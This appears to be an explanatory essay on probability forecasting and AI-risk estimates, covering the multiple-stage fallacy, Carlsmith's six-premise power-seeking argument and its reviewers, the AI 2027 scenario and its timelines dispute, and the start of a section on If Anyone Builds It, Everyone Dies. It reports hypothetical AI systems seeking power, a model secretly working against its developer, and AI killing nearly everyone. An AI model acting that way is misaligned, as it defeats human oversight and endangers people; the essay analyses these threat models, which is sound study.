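### The case for splitting a forecast into steps

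The chain rule is a theorem, so if the product is wrong, either one of the probabilities is wrong or the event did not need all of the stages. Yudkowsky nevertheless advised people not to multiply stage probabilities at all. His second example, which he considered far worse than Silver's, was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman had listed the things that could go wrong and multiplied the chances of avoiding each one.

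Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that every probability in the estimate already assumed that the earlier steps had gone well. Kaufman also saw only one serious route to revival, which was to scan the brain and run it on a computer. Kaufman argued that the chemicals used in freezing are so toxic that physical revival had less than a 0.1% chance. Kaufman denied being a motivated sceptic, having wanted cryonics to work and decided beforehand what probability would justify signing up.

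Kaufman conceded some of the criticism, agreeing that it is hard to imagine having been surprised several times in a row and that a first version of the estimate had so many catch-all categories that "other reasons" alone gave a 75% chance of failure. A reader who partly sided with Yudkowsky pointed out that Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen properly and stay frozen. If that did happen, one likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make the later steps more likely too. The reader doubted that anyone could adjust some thirty probabilities for possibilities like this.

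Kaufman argued that two examples were not enough to show that the method usually fails. He asked readers for more and offered one in which it works. Businesses routinely estimate what share of the people who see an advertisement will buy, by multiplying the share who click on it, the share of those who open an account, and so on. Kaufman says that this works much better than guessing the final share directly. Unlike Silver, these businesses have data on thousands of customers. They measure each rate among people who have already completed the previous step, so they get conditional rates without having to imagine that the earlier steps have happened.

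Many good forecasters also split questions into parts. Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, note that Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner consider this habit a key to the success of "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

A single overall figure can also hide a forecaster's assumptions. Suppose two people each gave Trump a 20% chance in 2015, one because they expected his support to collapse before the voting and the other because they expected party leaders to block him at the convention. By March 2016 the first should have changed their mind completely and the second only a little, but nobody could have known this from the 20% figure alone. When someone refuses to break down the probability of an AI disaster, readers likewise cannot tell which steps the figure depends on or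 what evidence should change it.

### What one failed forecast shows

Trump's nomination is evidence that the 2% forecast was too low, but not proof, because events with a probability of 2% happen one time in fifty. Suppose a reader had been 90% sure that the right figure was 2% and had thought there was a 10% chance it was 25%. The nomination would have been 12.5 times as likely under the higher figure, so the reader should afterwards think it 58% probable that the higher figure was right.

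Drawing a conclusion about the method is harder. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that telling a good forecast of 70% from a poor one of 60% takes the outcomes of many questions. People also remember Silver's forecast because it failed. FiveThirtyEight had compared Trump to Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, who ran for the nomination four years earlier. Six stages at 50% would have given each of them 2% as well, and both lost, but nobody cites them as successes for the method. The stronger criticisms of Silver's forecast do not depend on who won. Anyone could have noticed in August 2015 that the stages shared an unknown, or that giving each of the seventeen candidates a 2% chance adds up to only 34%.

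### Experiments on decomposition

Several experiments have compared direct estimates with estimates built from parts. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, gave 280 people ten estimation problems, such as the number of car accidents in the United States each year. Some people estimated the quantity directly, and others estimated several components that the researchers then multiplied. For car accidents, the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of 93 on average, while the multiplied estimates were wrong by a factor of 1.9. Using components improved the estimates for five of the six very large quantities but worsened them for three of the four smaller ones, including the yearly number of Argentine immigrants, where the average error grew from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47.

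MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that splitting helps when people know more about the parts than about the whole, and when their errors do not all go in the same direction. If two components are both 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. Silver's stages probably failed the second condition. A forecaster who underestimates how strong a candidate is will set the probability too low at every stage, and multiplying the stages compounds those errors.

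In April 2019, Gomez and colleagues asked 96 people in Spain to estimate the chance of each of three real decisions happening within 30 days: Theresa May calling an election, the head of Coca-Cola announcing a cannabis drink, and Rafael Nadal entering a hard-court tournament. For each case, the participants then estimated how likely success was and how likely it would have to be before the decision-maker would act. The researchers combined these two answers using four formulas. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not), so lower scores are better.

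Three of the formulas beat the direct forecasts. The fourth, which treated the person as certain to act whenever success looked likely enough, did worse. Splitting the question seemed to help the weakest forecasters and harm the best. Part of the benefit may have come from caution, because one of the successful formulas can never give an answer below 27% or above 73%, which limits the penalty for a confident mistake. Under every formula, about half the forecasts still scored worse than a constant guess of 50%. Because there were only three events, the result could have been different in another month.

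Results with AI forecasters are mixed. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 additions to a basic prompt on 100 questions, using four models from 2024. The average Brier score was 0.007 worse when the models were told to break an event into components and 0.008 better when they were told to divide up the time period, but neither difference was statistically significant.

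Bosse and colleagues gave the models more help. For each of 500 questions, an AI agent wrote three to five smaller questions, and GPT-5 researched and answered them. Gemini 3 Pro then received these answers and made the final forecast. Its average Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, and it did better with the smaller questions in 94.4% of random resamplings of the data. The improvement may be due to the extra research, which gave the model more information, some of it gathered two days later. The researchers did not multiply the answers to the smaller questions, so the model could ignore any that seemed irrelevant or unreliable.

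These experiments give some support to thinking about the parts of a question before answering it. None of them tested Silver's procedure, in which a person gives a probability to each stage of a single future event and multiplies the probabilities, so they do not show whether the product is a better forecast than a direct estimate.

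## Carlsmith's six premises for catastrophe from power-seeking AI

Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used the same method as Silver in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the probability that by 2070 people will lose control of AI systems that then permanently take power from humanity. He split this event into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

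The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith worries that power helps with almost any goal, so a capable planner with a badly chosen goal would have a reason to seek power. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

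| Premise | What it claims will happen by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability of all premises so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to release | 40% | 21% |
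| Serious harm | Some released systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's lowest figures are for Difficulty and Disempowerment. On Difficulty, he argued that a developer only needs a system that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, and he expected ordinary testing to expose many of those that would misbehave. He thought it would be very hard to build a system that would never seek power. On Disempowerment, he stressed that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, falls far short of the loss of all human power. His doubt about Incentives is mainly that specialised tools, which make no plans of their own, may be good enough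 for most work.

The 5% is a lower limit, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises is false. Someone might build such a system out of curiosity, or release one by accident. Carlsmith added "a percentage point or two" for such cases, which makes 6 or 7%. Since there is a 95% chance that at least one premise is false, this addition implies only a 1 or 2% chance of catastrophe if at least one premise is false.

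In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. In a November 2025 post, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he still gave a double-digit probability that advanced AI will destroy or disempower humanity. He was about to join Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models, and described himself as substantially more worried about this kind of risk than the typical person there.

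### How far the total moves

Modest changes to the premises' probabilities have a large effect on the total. If every figure except the one for Catastrophe rises by 10 percentage points, the total goes from 5% to 12%. If those same figures fall by 10 points, it drops to 1.8%. The table shows the effect of changing only one or two of the probabilities.

| Change to Carlsmith's figures | Total |
|---|---|
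| None | 5.1% |
| Feasibility and Incentives both 100% | 9.9% |
| Difficulty 75% instead of 40% | 9.6% |
| Disempowerment 80% instead of 40% | 10.3% |
| Difficulty 75% and Disempowerment 80% | 19% |
| Disempowerment 5% instead of 40% | 0.6% |

A reader who thinks progress since 2021 has shown that companies can build such systems and want to, but who agrees with Carlsmith about everything else, would put the risk at about 10%. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures for all the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

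Twelve reviewers gave their own estimates, most of them premise by premise. The lowest overall estimate was 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, who assigned 0.1% to Difficulty and 0.5% to Disempowerment. The highest was above 77%, from Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at the time, a group that has long warned about advanced AI.

### Whether catastrophe or survival is the chain

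Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, suspected that much of Carlsmith's estimate came from dividing the argument into steps. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain about a claim give it a probability near 50%. Multiplying six such probabilities gives about 1 in 64, or 1.6%, while multiplying three gives about 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares considered this a case of the multiple-stage fallacy.

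Carlsmith anticipated this problem, and an appendix to his report restates the argument with three premises: such systems become feasible (65%), building safe ones is much harder than building dangerous but attractive ones (35%), and the dangerous ones disempower humanity catastrophically (20%). The product is 4.6%, which he rounds to 5%. The short version should give a probability at least as high as the long one, because it also covers cases without strong incentives, but the difference is too small to matter. Carlsmith admitted that this was a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

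The appendix also turns the argument around, to counter the feeling that a low probability is always the more careful answer. In the three-premise version, there is a 35% chance that the systems are not feasible. If they are feasible, there is a 65% chance that safe ones are not much harder to build. If they are much harder, there is still an 80% chance that no catastrophic loss of power follows. Any one of these is enough for safety, so the probability of safety is:

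0.35 + (0.65 × 0.65) + (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80) = 0.95

Soares replied that this does not answer his objection, because it is the same calculation done for safety instead of catastrophe. Safety still needs only one step to fail, so a person who answers 50% each time will find it very probable. His objection would apply equally to the four ways of surviving that Cappelen and colleagues list, since any one of them is enough.

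Soares also wanted to see survival written as a chain of conditions. In his example, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take the danger seriously and handle it competently. Illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said these were not his own numbers, but he used them to show that someone who seems cautious can reach a very different answer by listing the conditions for survival instead of those for catastrophe. He later argued in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that many routes lead to disaster.

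Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that survival needs all three conditions. Humanity might have less than 20 years and still cope, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. The 22.5% is therefore only a lower limit on the chance of survival, as Carlsmith's 5% is for catastrophe. If survival is certain when all three conditions hold and has a 50% chance when at least one fails, the total is 22.5% + (77.5% × 50%), or about 61%.

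Carlsmith also argued that some claims really are conjunctive, however people phrase them, and that the probabilities of their parts should be multiplied. His example was a prediction that you will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. If one underlying fact makes several premises more likely, he thought the argument should include that fact as a premise with its own probability. In the Trump case, the fact might have been that Trump was a very effective campaigner. For AI, it might be that the systems' abilities increase very suddenly, or that governments and companies are generally incompetent. But Carlsmith saw little connection between how hard it is to make AI safe and how soon powerful AI arrives.

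Soares's estimates suggest that the number of premises matters less than he feared. He gave probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% for the three-premise version, which multiply to 77%. With all six premises he got 69%, and he took the drop as a sign that he had not fully escaped the fallacy himself. That drop was 8 percentage points, while he and Carlsmith differed by more than 60 points on the same six premises. Most of their disagreement must therefore be about AI and how people will respond to it. Both estimates could still be too low if neither Soares nor Carlsmith raised the later probabilities enough.

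Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the report, thought Carlsmith should have asked how humanity could reach a "win condition", a term from strategy board games for a position from which a player is fairly sure to win. In one such position, the main developers have agreed to slow down and safe AI systems prevent anyone from building dangerous ones. Safety has to last and to hold for every developer, but readers who are asked about catastrophe tend to consider whether one system will go wrong. If 20 developers each had an independent 90% chance of never releasing a dangerous system, the chance that none of them ever did would be 12%. Lifland thought that very high probabilities for some premises might therefore be right, even though they feel overconfident.

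Carlsmith agreed that humanity needs to reach a state in which nobody releases such systems, and that he could have emphasised this more. He did not want to estimate the chance of a good future in general, because that would include the misuse of safe AI, disappointing but non-disastrous outcomes, and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland answered that one could leave those out and still ask which states are stable enough to prevent a catastrophe. Lifland's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 30%, and Lifland put the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35 to 40%.

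Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, objected to the 5% estimate itself. It implies 95% confidence that there will be no catastrophe, which he considered a very strong claim about something so uncertain. He asked how the world would look different today if catastrophe really were coming. He accepted that a claim with enough unlikely parts can deserve 5%, just as nobody should expect to draw the magenta ball from an urn with balls of seventeen colours. But he did not think AI catastrophe was that kind of claim, and he suspected that people who worry about AI give low numbers to avoid sounding like cranks.

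Carlsmith had himself felt that the argument described "a very specific way things could go", and that such forecasts are usually wrong. He told Bensinger that 5% might well be too low, but that the way to find out was to examine the arguments. He would raise his estimate if a large, established body of experts, comparable to climate scientists, agreed on a higher figure, or if people with a record of predicting such events decades ahead expected this catastrophe. To discuss what we would see if the catastrophe were coming, he imagined Bob, who has been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions. Even if Bob is right this time, the world may look the same as it would if he were wrong, and we should still doubt him.

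Bob's record is a reason to doubt his next prediction, but there is no such record for AI. Whether 95% confidence is too high depends on the question Soares and Carlsmith had been arguing about, which is whether a catastrophe needs several separate things to go wrong or survival needs several separate things to go right.

### The superforecasters' figures

Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, asked some of them to review the report and estimate the probability of each premise. Open Philanthropy funded the work. The forecasters first worked alone and then challenged one another on a shared platform. The table gives the medians of their final forecasts, from May 2023, alongside estimates from three people in the earlier debate.

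| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters | Lifland | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 80% | 65% | 85% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Difficulty | 40% | 58% | 75% | 90% |
| Serious harm | 65% | 25% | 90% | 95% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 80% | 95% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% | 30% | 69% |

The superforecasters' figures imply a 42% chance that companies can build such systems, want to, and find safe ones much harder to make, which is twice Carlsmith's 21%. They were more optimistic than he was about how people would handle the consequences, but they still gave about a 10% chance that power-seeking AI will do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, not far below his 13.5%. They disagreed with him most about whether harm on that scale would grow into the loss of all human power. Carlsmith gave this a 40% chance, and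 the superforecasters gave it 5%.

Soares and Carlsmith had argued about this step. Soares expected few disasters of intermediate size, because an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage could probably kill everyone. He also thought society would fail to learn from any warning, as he believed it was failing to learn from the coronavirus pandemic, after which governments had not even banned risky virus experiments. Carlsmith found the virus example fairly convincing, but pointed to the strong public reaction to much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Three Mile Island. If an AI crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people, he expected research bans and threats of war against countries that built large computing centres. He was still considering a higher figure for Disempowerment, because whatever caused a trillion-dollar disaster could also cause a complete loss of control.

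Replacing the superforecasters' 40% for Catastrophe with Carlsmith's 95% raises the product of their six probabilities only from 0.2% to 0.5%. Carlsmith regards this premise as largely a question of ethics and was reluctant to defer to forecasters on it.

The forecasters also directly estimated the probability that all six premises were true, and their median answer was 1%, five times the product. The multiple-stage fallacy could explain this gap if they didn't raise their probabilities for the later premises enough when assuming the earlier ones were true. The gap may also come from multiplying the median answers to six questions. A different forecaster may have given each median, so the product need not match the median of the forecasters' overall estimates. But a gap can also occur within one person's answers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the twelve earlier reviewers, gave six probabilities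 that multiply to 44% and an overall estimate of 65%.

The superforecasters also answered a broader question. They gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200 if artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) arrives by 2070, and a 40% chance that it arrives by then. Multiplying the two gives a risk of 2.4%. The broader question allowed 130 more years and did not require Carlsmith's premises, which may be why the answer is higher than 1%.

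Carlsmith lowered his confidence somewhat but did not move far towards the superforecasters' figures. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and they have less of a track record on questions about the distant future. He had already assumed that many thoughtful people would consider the risk lower than he did. But he accepted that if higher figures from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, lower ones had to make him less worried.

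### Distributions and the choice of average

In 2022 an EA Forum writer called Froolow entered the essay "Dissolving AI Risk" in a competition for arguments that could change a charitable fund's estimates of the danger from AI. Froolow kept the structure of Carlsmith's argument but replaced the single probability for each step with the range of answers from a survey. A computer then made many synthetic forecasts, each time drawing one answer for each step and multiplying them together.

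The resulting forecasts varied widely. Froolow concluded that there is about a 33% chance that the risk is below 1% and about an 8% chance that it is above 35%. The headline figure, 1.6%, is the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate this, one converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. The ordinary mean of the same forecasts is 9.65%, six times as high.

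A simpler example shows why the two differ. Suppose a forecaster thinks each of six premises is equally likely to have a probability of 30% or 90%, independently of the others. Each premise averages 60%, and multiplying the averages gives 0.6^6, or 4.7%. The mean of all the possible products is also 4.7%, because the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means. But the median product is 0.9^3 × 0.3^3, or 2.0%, which is also the geometric mean of the products. About two-thirds of the combinations give less than 4.7%. One combination in 64 has all six premises at 90% and gives 53%, and high results like this raise the mean above the median.

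Uncertainty about each step therefore lowers the typical forecast but not the average. If the uncertainties are linked, the average changes too. For example, if all six premises are equally likely to be at 90% together or at 30% together, the average is 27%, for the same reason that the shared unknown raised Trump's chances.

One reader, who worked at the fund's parent foundation but had no part in judging the competition, argued that anyone who has to act on a single probability should use the ordinary mean. Suppose you can win $80 or lose $20 on a bet, and you think your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. Your overall chance of winning is 25%, so the bet gains you $5 on average and is worth taking. The geometric mean of the odds gives a chance of only about 9%. If you used that figure, you would expect to lose about $11 on average and would wrongly turn the bet down.

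The geometric mean has a better justification when the numbers are different people's opinions about the same question. If three experts put the odds of an event at 1 to 10, 1 to 100 and 1 to 1,000, the geometric mean of the odds is 1 to 100, or about 1%. The ordinary mean of their probabilities is 3.4% and depends almost entirely on the most worried expert. Several of Froolow's readers accepted the geometric mean as a reasonable default for combining forecasts. The synthetic forecasts are harder to classify, because they come from people's opinions but Froolow also described them as worlds we might live in. If they are possible worlds, the probability of catastrophe is their ordinary mean, 9.65%, rather than their geometric mean, 1.6%.

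Froolow preferred the geometric mean only weakly and thought that the whole distribution mattered more than any average. A fund that prepares for a moderate risk may be badly prepared both for a world with almost no risk and for one with a great deal. The critic replied that a distribution helps only if it separates what a fund can influence from what it cannot. For example, a 10% risk could represent an even chance of a 1% or a 19% risk, or a 10% chance of a 99.1% risk and a 90% chance of a 0.1% risk. Neither description shows whether the fund's money could change the outcome.

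The combined estimate from the twelve reviews of Carlsmith's report depends heavily on the choice of average. If "over 77%" is counted as 77% and "under 0.001%" as 0.001%, the ordinary mean of the reviewers' overall estimates is 17%, the median is just under 3%, and the geometric mean of the odds is equivalent to a probability of 1.3%. Removing Thorstad's estimate raises the geometric result to 3.4%, but the ordinary mean only to 18%.

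The reviewers' figures also show that drawing a probability for each premise separately can hide correlations between them. Ten of the reviewers, counting Soares, gave figures for all six premises. When each reviewer's own figures are multiplied together, the mean of the ten products is 17%. When the figures are mixed at random, so that one reviewer's figure for Difficulty may be multiplied by another's for Disempowerment, the mean falls to 7.6%. Reviewers who were pessimistic about one premise tended to be pessimistic about the others, and mixing their figures removes that correlation.

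## AI 2027: a forecast written as a detailed story

Carlsmith reduced the argument that AI is dangerous to six general premises. Two reviewers of his report, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, later took the opposite approach and wrote a story. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI could surpass humans at every mental task by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Lifland worked on it with Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

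In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI systems mainly to speed up its own research. China steals one of them in February 2027. By March a newer system can do the work of the best human programmers, and by September its successor, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 has goals of its own and secretly works against the company. Researchers find signs of this and write a memo, which a whistleblower leaks to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government officials must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese rival only two months behind.

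The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, the company continues as before. The AI designs successors that share its goals, people come to rely on these successors to run almost everything, and in 2030 the successors kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI, and humans stay in control. AI 2027 also has supplements with forecasts of computing power, security, the goals of future AI systems, the arrival of superhuman AI programmers, and the speed of progress after that.

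### How probable the whole story is

The authors presented the story as one of many possible futures. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said they chose what seemed most likely on the big questions, such as whether AI systems would develop the wrong goals, but then had to fill in details they considered unlikely. He recalled giving a probability of "maybe 10% or 20%" to their account of the goals the AI ends up with.

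Choosing the most likely event at every point would also have made the story unrealistic. Lifland imagines a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A story written this way would never include such an event, yet the chance of at least one in the 30 months from mid-2025 to the end of 2027 would be 60%. Lifland thought AI 2027 should perhaps have included more surprises, although each would have given critics another improbable detail to attack.

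The date in the title was the authors' most likely single year, not their median forecast, which can be well later. Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and less in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the total does not pass 50% until 2029, and there is an 80% chance that 2027 is wrong. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the project began and had moved to 2028 by publication, while Lifland's was 2031. Moving the events to a later year would have required a lot of rewriting, so the authors mostly kept the original dates.

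The table below uses invented numbers to show how quickly the story's probability falls. It starts with the broad claim that AI will automate AI research by the end of 2030, then adds six specific claims from the story. Each probability is conditional on all the claims above it being true.

| Claim | Illustrative probability, given the claims above | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
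| AI automates AI research by the end of 2030 | 60% | 60% |
| This happens in 2027 | 30% | 18% |
| China has already stolen a recent model from the leading company | 30% | 5.4% |
| The company's best AI secretly works against it | 50% | 2.7% |
| Researchers find evidence of this, and someone leaks it | 30% | 0.8% |
| The company races on regardless | 60% | 0.5% |
| The AI kills almost everyone by the end of 2030 | 30% | 0.15% |

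The full story is about 400 times less probable than the broad claim, even though each step has a probability of at least 30%. Anyone who finds the full story more convincing than the broad claim commits the conjunction fallacy.

Like Carlsmith's 5%, the 0.15% is only a lower limit on the danger, because AI could kill almost everyone even if the story is wrong about the Chinese spies, the leaked memo and the 2027 date. Lifland similarly thinks that once everyone relies on AI systems with the wrong goals, the outcome no longer depends on the biological weapon in particular.

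### Reasons for writing a story, and the risk

*AI 2027* gives several reasons for being so specific. It compares its scenario to the American military's exercises about a war over Taiwan, which are useful for planning even though no real war would follow the script. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises of its own. Specific predictions also let readers say exactly where they disagree and check later who was right. An earlier scenario that Kokotajlo published in August 2021 got many things wrong, but it correctly predicted American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

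For the slowdown ending, the authors wanted a good outcome that would still work if two or three extra months were not enough to make the AI safe. Lifland told AXRP that they tried for a while but could not write one that seemed realistic, because it required implausible assumptions about international politics. Someone who says only that "governments will slow down if they have to", without working out the details, may never notice this difficulty. The authors' failure to write this ending is weak evidence that a longer slowdown is impossible, but it identifies a problem that planners need to solve.

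Lifland also said that a scenario feels more pressing and real than an abstract argument. This helped the story reach a wide audience, but it also worries critics. A story's vividness is not evidence that its events will happen, and this applies to the fictional takeover in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* too.

Experts are vulnerable to this effect too. In experiments described in his book *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock had political experts work through detailed scenarios of how different futures might come about. The experts then gave mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up to more than one.

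For example, suppose a reader of *AI 2027* starts with a 30% probability that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every mental task, arrives by 2030. After imagining several routes in detail, the reader gives 25% to a race like the one in the story, 20% to a slowdown that still ends in superintelligence, and 10% to all other routes. These add up to 55%. If the reader still gives 70% to no superintelligence by 2030, the total is 125%.

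Dividing every figure by 1.25 brings the total back to 100%, but the probability of superintelligence is still 44%, well above the original 30%. The correction doesn't remove any exaggeration that the stories caused. How much of the increase is justified depends on what each story gave the reader besides a vivid picture, such as a measured trend or a cause they had not considered.

### The dispute over the timelines model

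In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published a long critique of the model behind the story's dates. titotal suspected that *AI 2027* had spread so widely because it combined a compelling story with research that looked rigorous, and argued that the research did not deserve the trust it received.

One part of the model extrapolates the "time horizon" of AI systems. This is the length of the programming tasks that they can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled human. The model started from 15 minutes. In one version, to which the forecasters gave about 40% of the weight, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then:

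4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + ...) = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. When another reader changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman programmer stayed in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The most likely date barely changed because it comes from the assumed shape of the curve.

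titotal also fitted two different curves to the 11 available measurements, and both fitted about equally well. One predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other predicted a time horizon of a few months. The full model had even more adjustable quantities, many of which the forecasters had to estimate by judgement. As with added events in a story, each one made the forecast look more thorough and gave it another way to be wrong.

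Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They agreed that a graph they had shared did not represent the model properly, dropped one of their arguments for accelerating progress and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. But they defended the idea that doublings get easier, because an AI that can do a 100-year task probably needs few new skills to do a 1,000-year one, whereas going from one day to ten days may require many. titotal doubted this, partly because AI systems have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from.

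Lifland and Kokotajlo also argued that any forecast of this kind must rely on judgement where data are missing, and that theirs was still the best available. Their corrected model had medians of 2029 and 2030 but still gave superhuman programmers a 25 to 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. One commenter objected that the least bad forecast is not necessarily a good one. Another thought the model was mainly useful for checking that the authors' expectations did not contradict known trends.

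That second description fits how they wrote the story. Lifland told AXRP that the forecasts of dates and speed mostly explained the authors' reasoning and did not generate the plot. The story and the model are not two independent reasons to expect superhuman AI in 2027, since both come from the same people's judgement. titotal's critique weakens the case for that date, but it does not address most of the other things the story assumes, such as an advanced AI working against its makers.

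### Revised dates and scores so far

The authors pushed their forecasts to later dates during 2025, then moved them partway back. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives their medians for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The April 2026 figures below are adjusted by the shift of about a year and a half reported in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

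| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Several newspapers misreported the 2025 changes by comparing the old most likely year with a new median. The authors moved their forecasts slightly earlier again in August 2026. By then they had three ways to predict when AI would automate coding, based on time horizons, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers, and all three gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took the agreement as a reason to be more confident. But the same few people chose the numbers for all three methods, and AI Futures Project acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously favoured their existing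 views.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own forecast, estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the story's pace. The review grouped the predictions into categories so that computing power, the subject of 7 of the 15, would not dominate the result. A plain average of the individual predictions gave 75%. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90%.

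| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | It reached 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this value by October |
| Leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its American rivals | The lead was 0 to 2 months |
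| China merges its AI projects from mid-2026 | The authors saw no sign of this by August 2026 |

The authors thought their largest error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen as they predicted, according to the survey they had chosen to measure it. They considered their account of coding automation in early 2026 very accurate. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that had contributed forecasts with later dates to the original project, recalls finding the scenario farfetched in 2025. A year later, its forecasters thought many of the scenario's specific predictions were remarkably close.

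Measuring the pace assumes that the world is following the story's path at a different speed. CXO Advisory's summary of Tetlock's book lists being "off on timing" among the defences that experts use after failed forecasts. The defence is more credible here because the authors published numbers in advance and changed their dates in response. Many experts change their minds too little. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that, after a surprise, experts who drew on many ideas changed their views 59% as much as they should have, and those committed to one big idea only 19%. Still, a pace of 75% cannot describe an event that may never happen, such as the merger of China's AI projects.

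The successful predictions so far also come from the part of the story that was easier to predict. "AI 2027" bases its account of 2025 and 2026 largely on existing trends in computing power and test scores, and warns that its forecast becomes substantially more uncertain after that. Someone who thinks superhuman AI is ten years away would also expect higher revenue and better coding systems, so these successes are only weak evidence for the story over slower alternatives. The theft of Agent-2, the discovery that Agent-4 is working against the company and the leaked memo are all set in 2027. Even if AI does automate AI research that year, the illustrative probability of the whole story rises only from 0.15% to 0.8%, because the other five commitments must still come true.

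## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: one chain of steps or many routes

*AI 2027* tied its catastrophe to a year, a theft and a leaked memo. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead claim to know how the story ends without knowing how it gets there. They argue that a superintelligence would kill everyone on Earth, whoever built it. Their thesis has a condition, which *IABIED Book Review* quotes: the builders must use "anything remotely like current techniques" and understand AI about as well as people do now. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which makes the same case more briefly in an essay, MIRI's *The Problem*. Between them, the book and the essay rely on six claims:

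1. AI can become far more capable than any human.
2. Someone builds such an AI with methods like today's.
3. The AI persistently pursues long-term goals.
4. Its goals are not the ones its makers wanted, and they give no weight to human survival.
5. Pursuing them leads the AI to do things that would kill everyone.
6. It is able to do these things, and nobody stops it in time.

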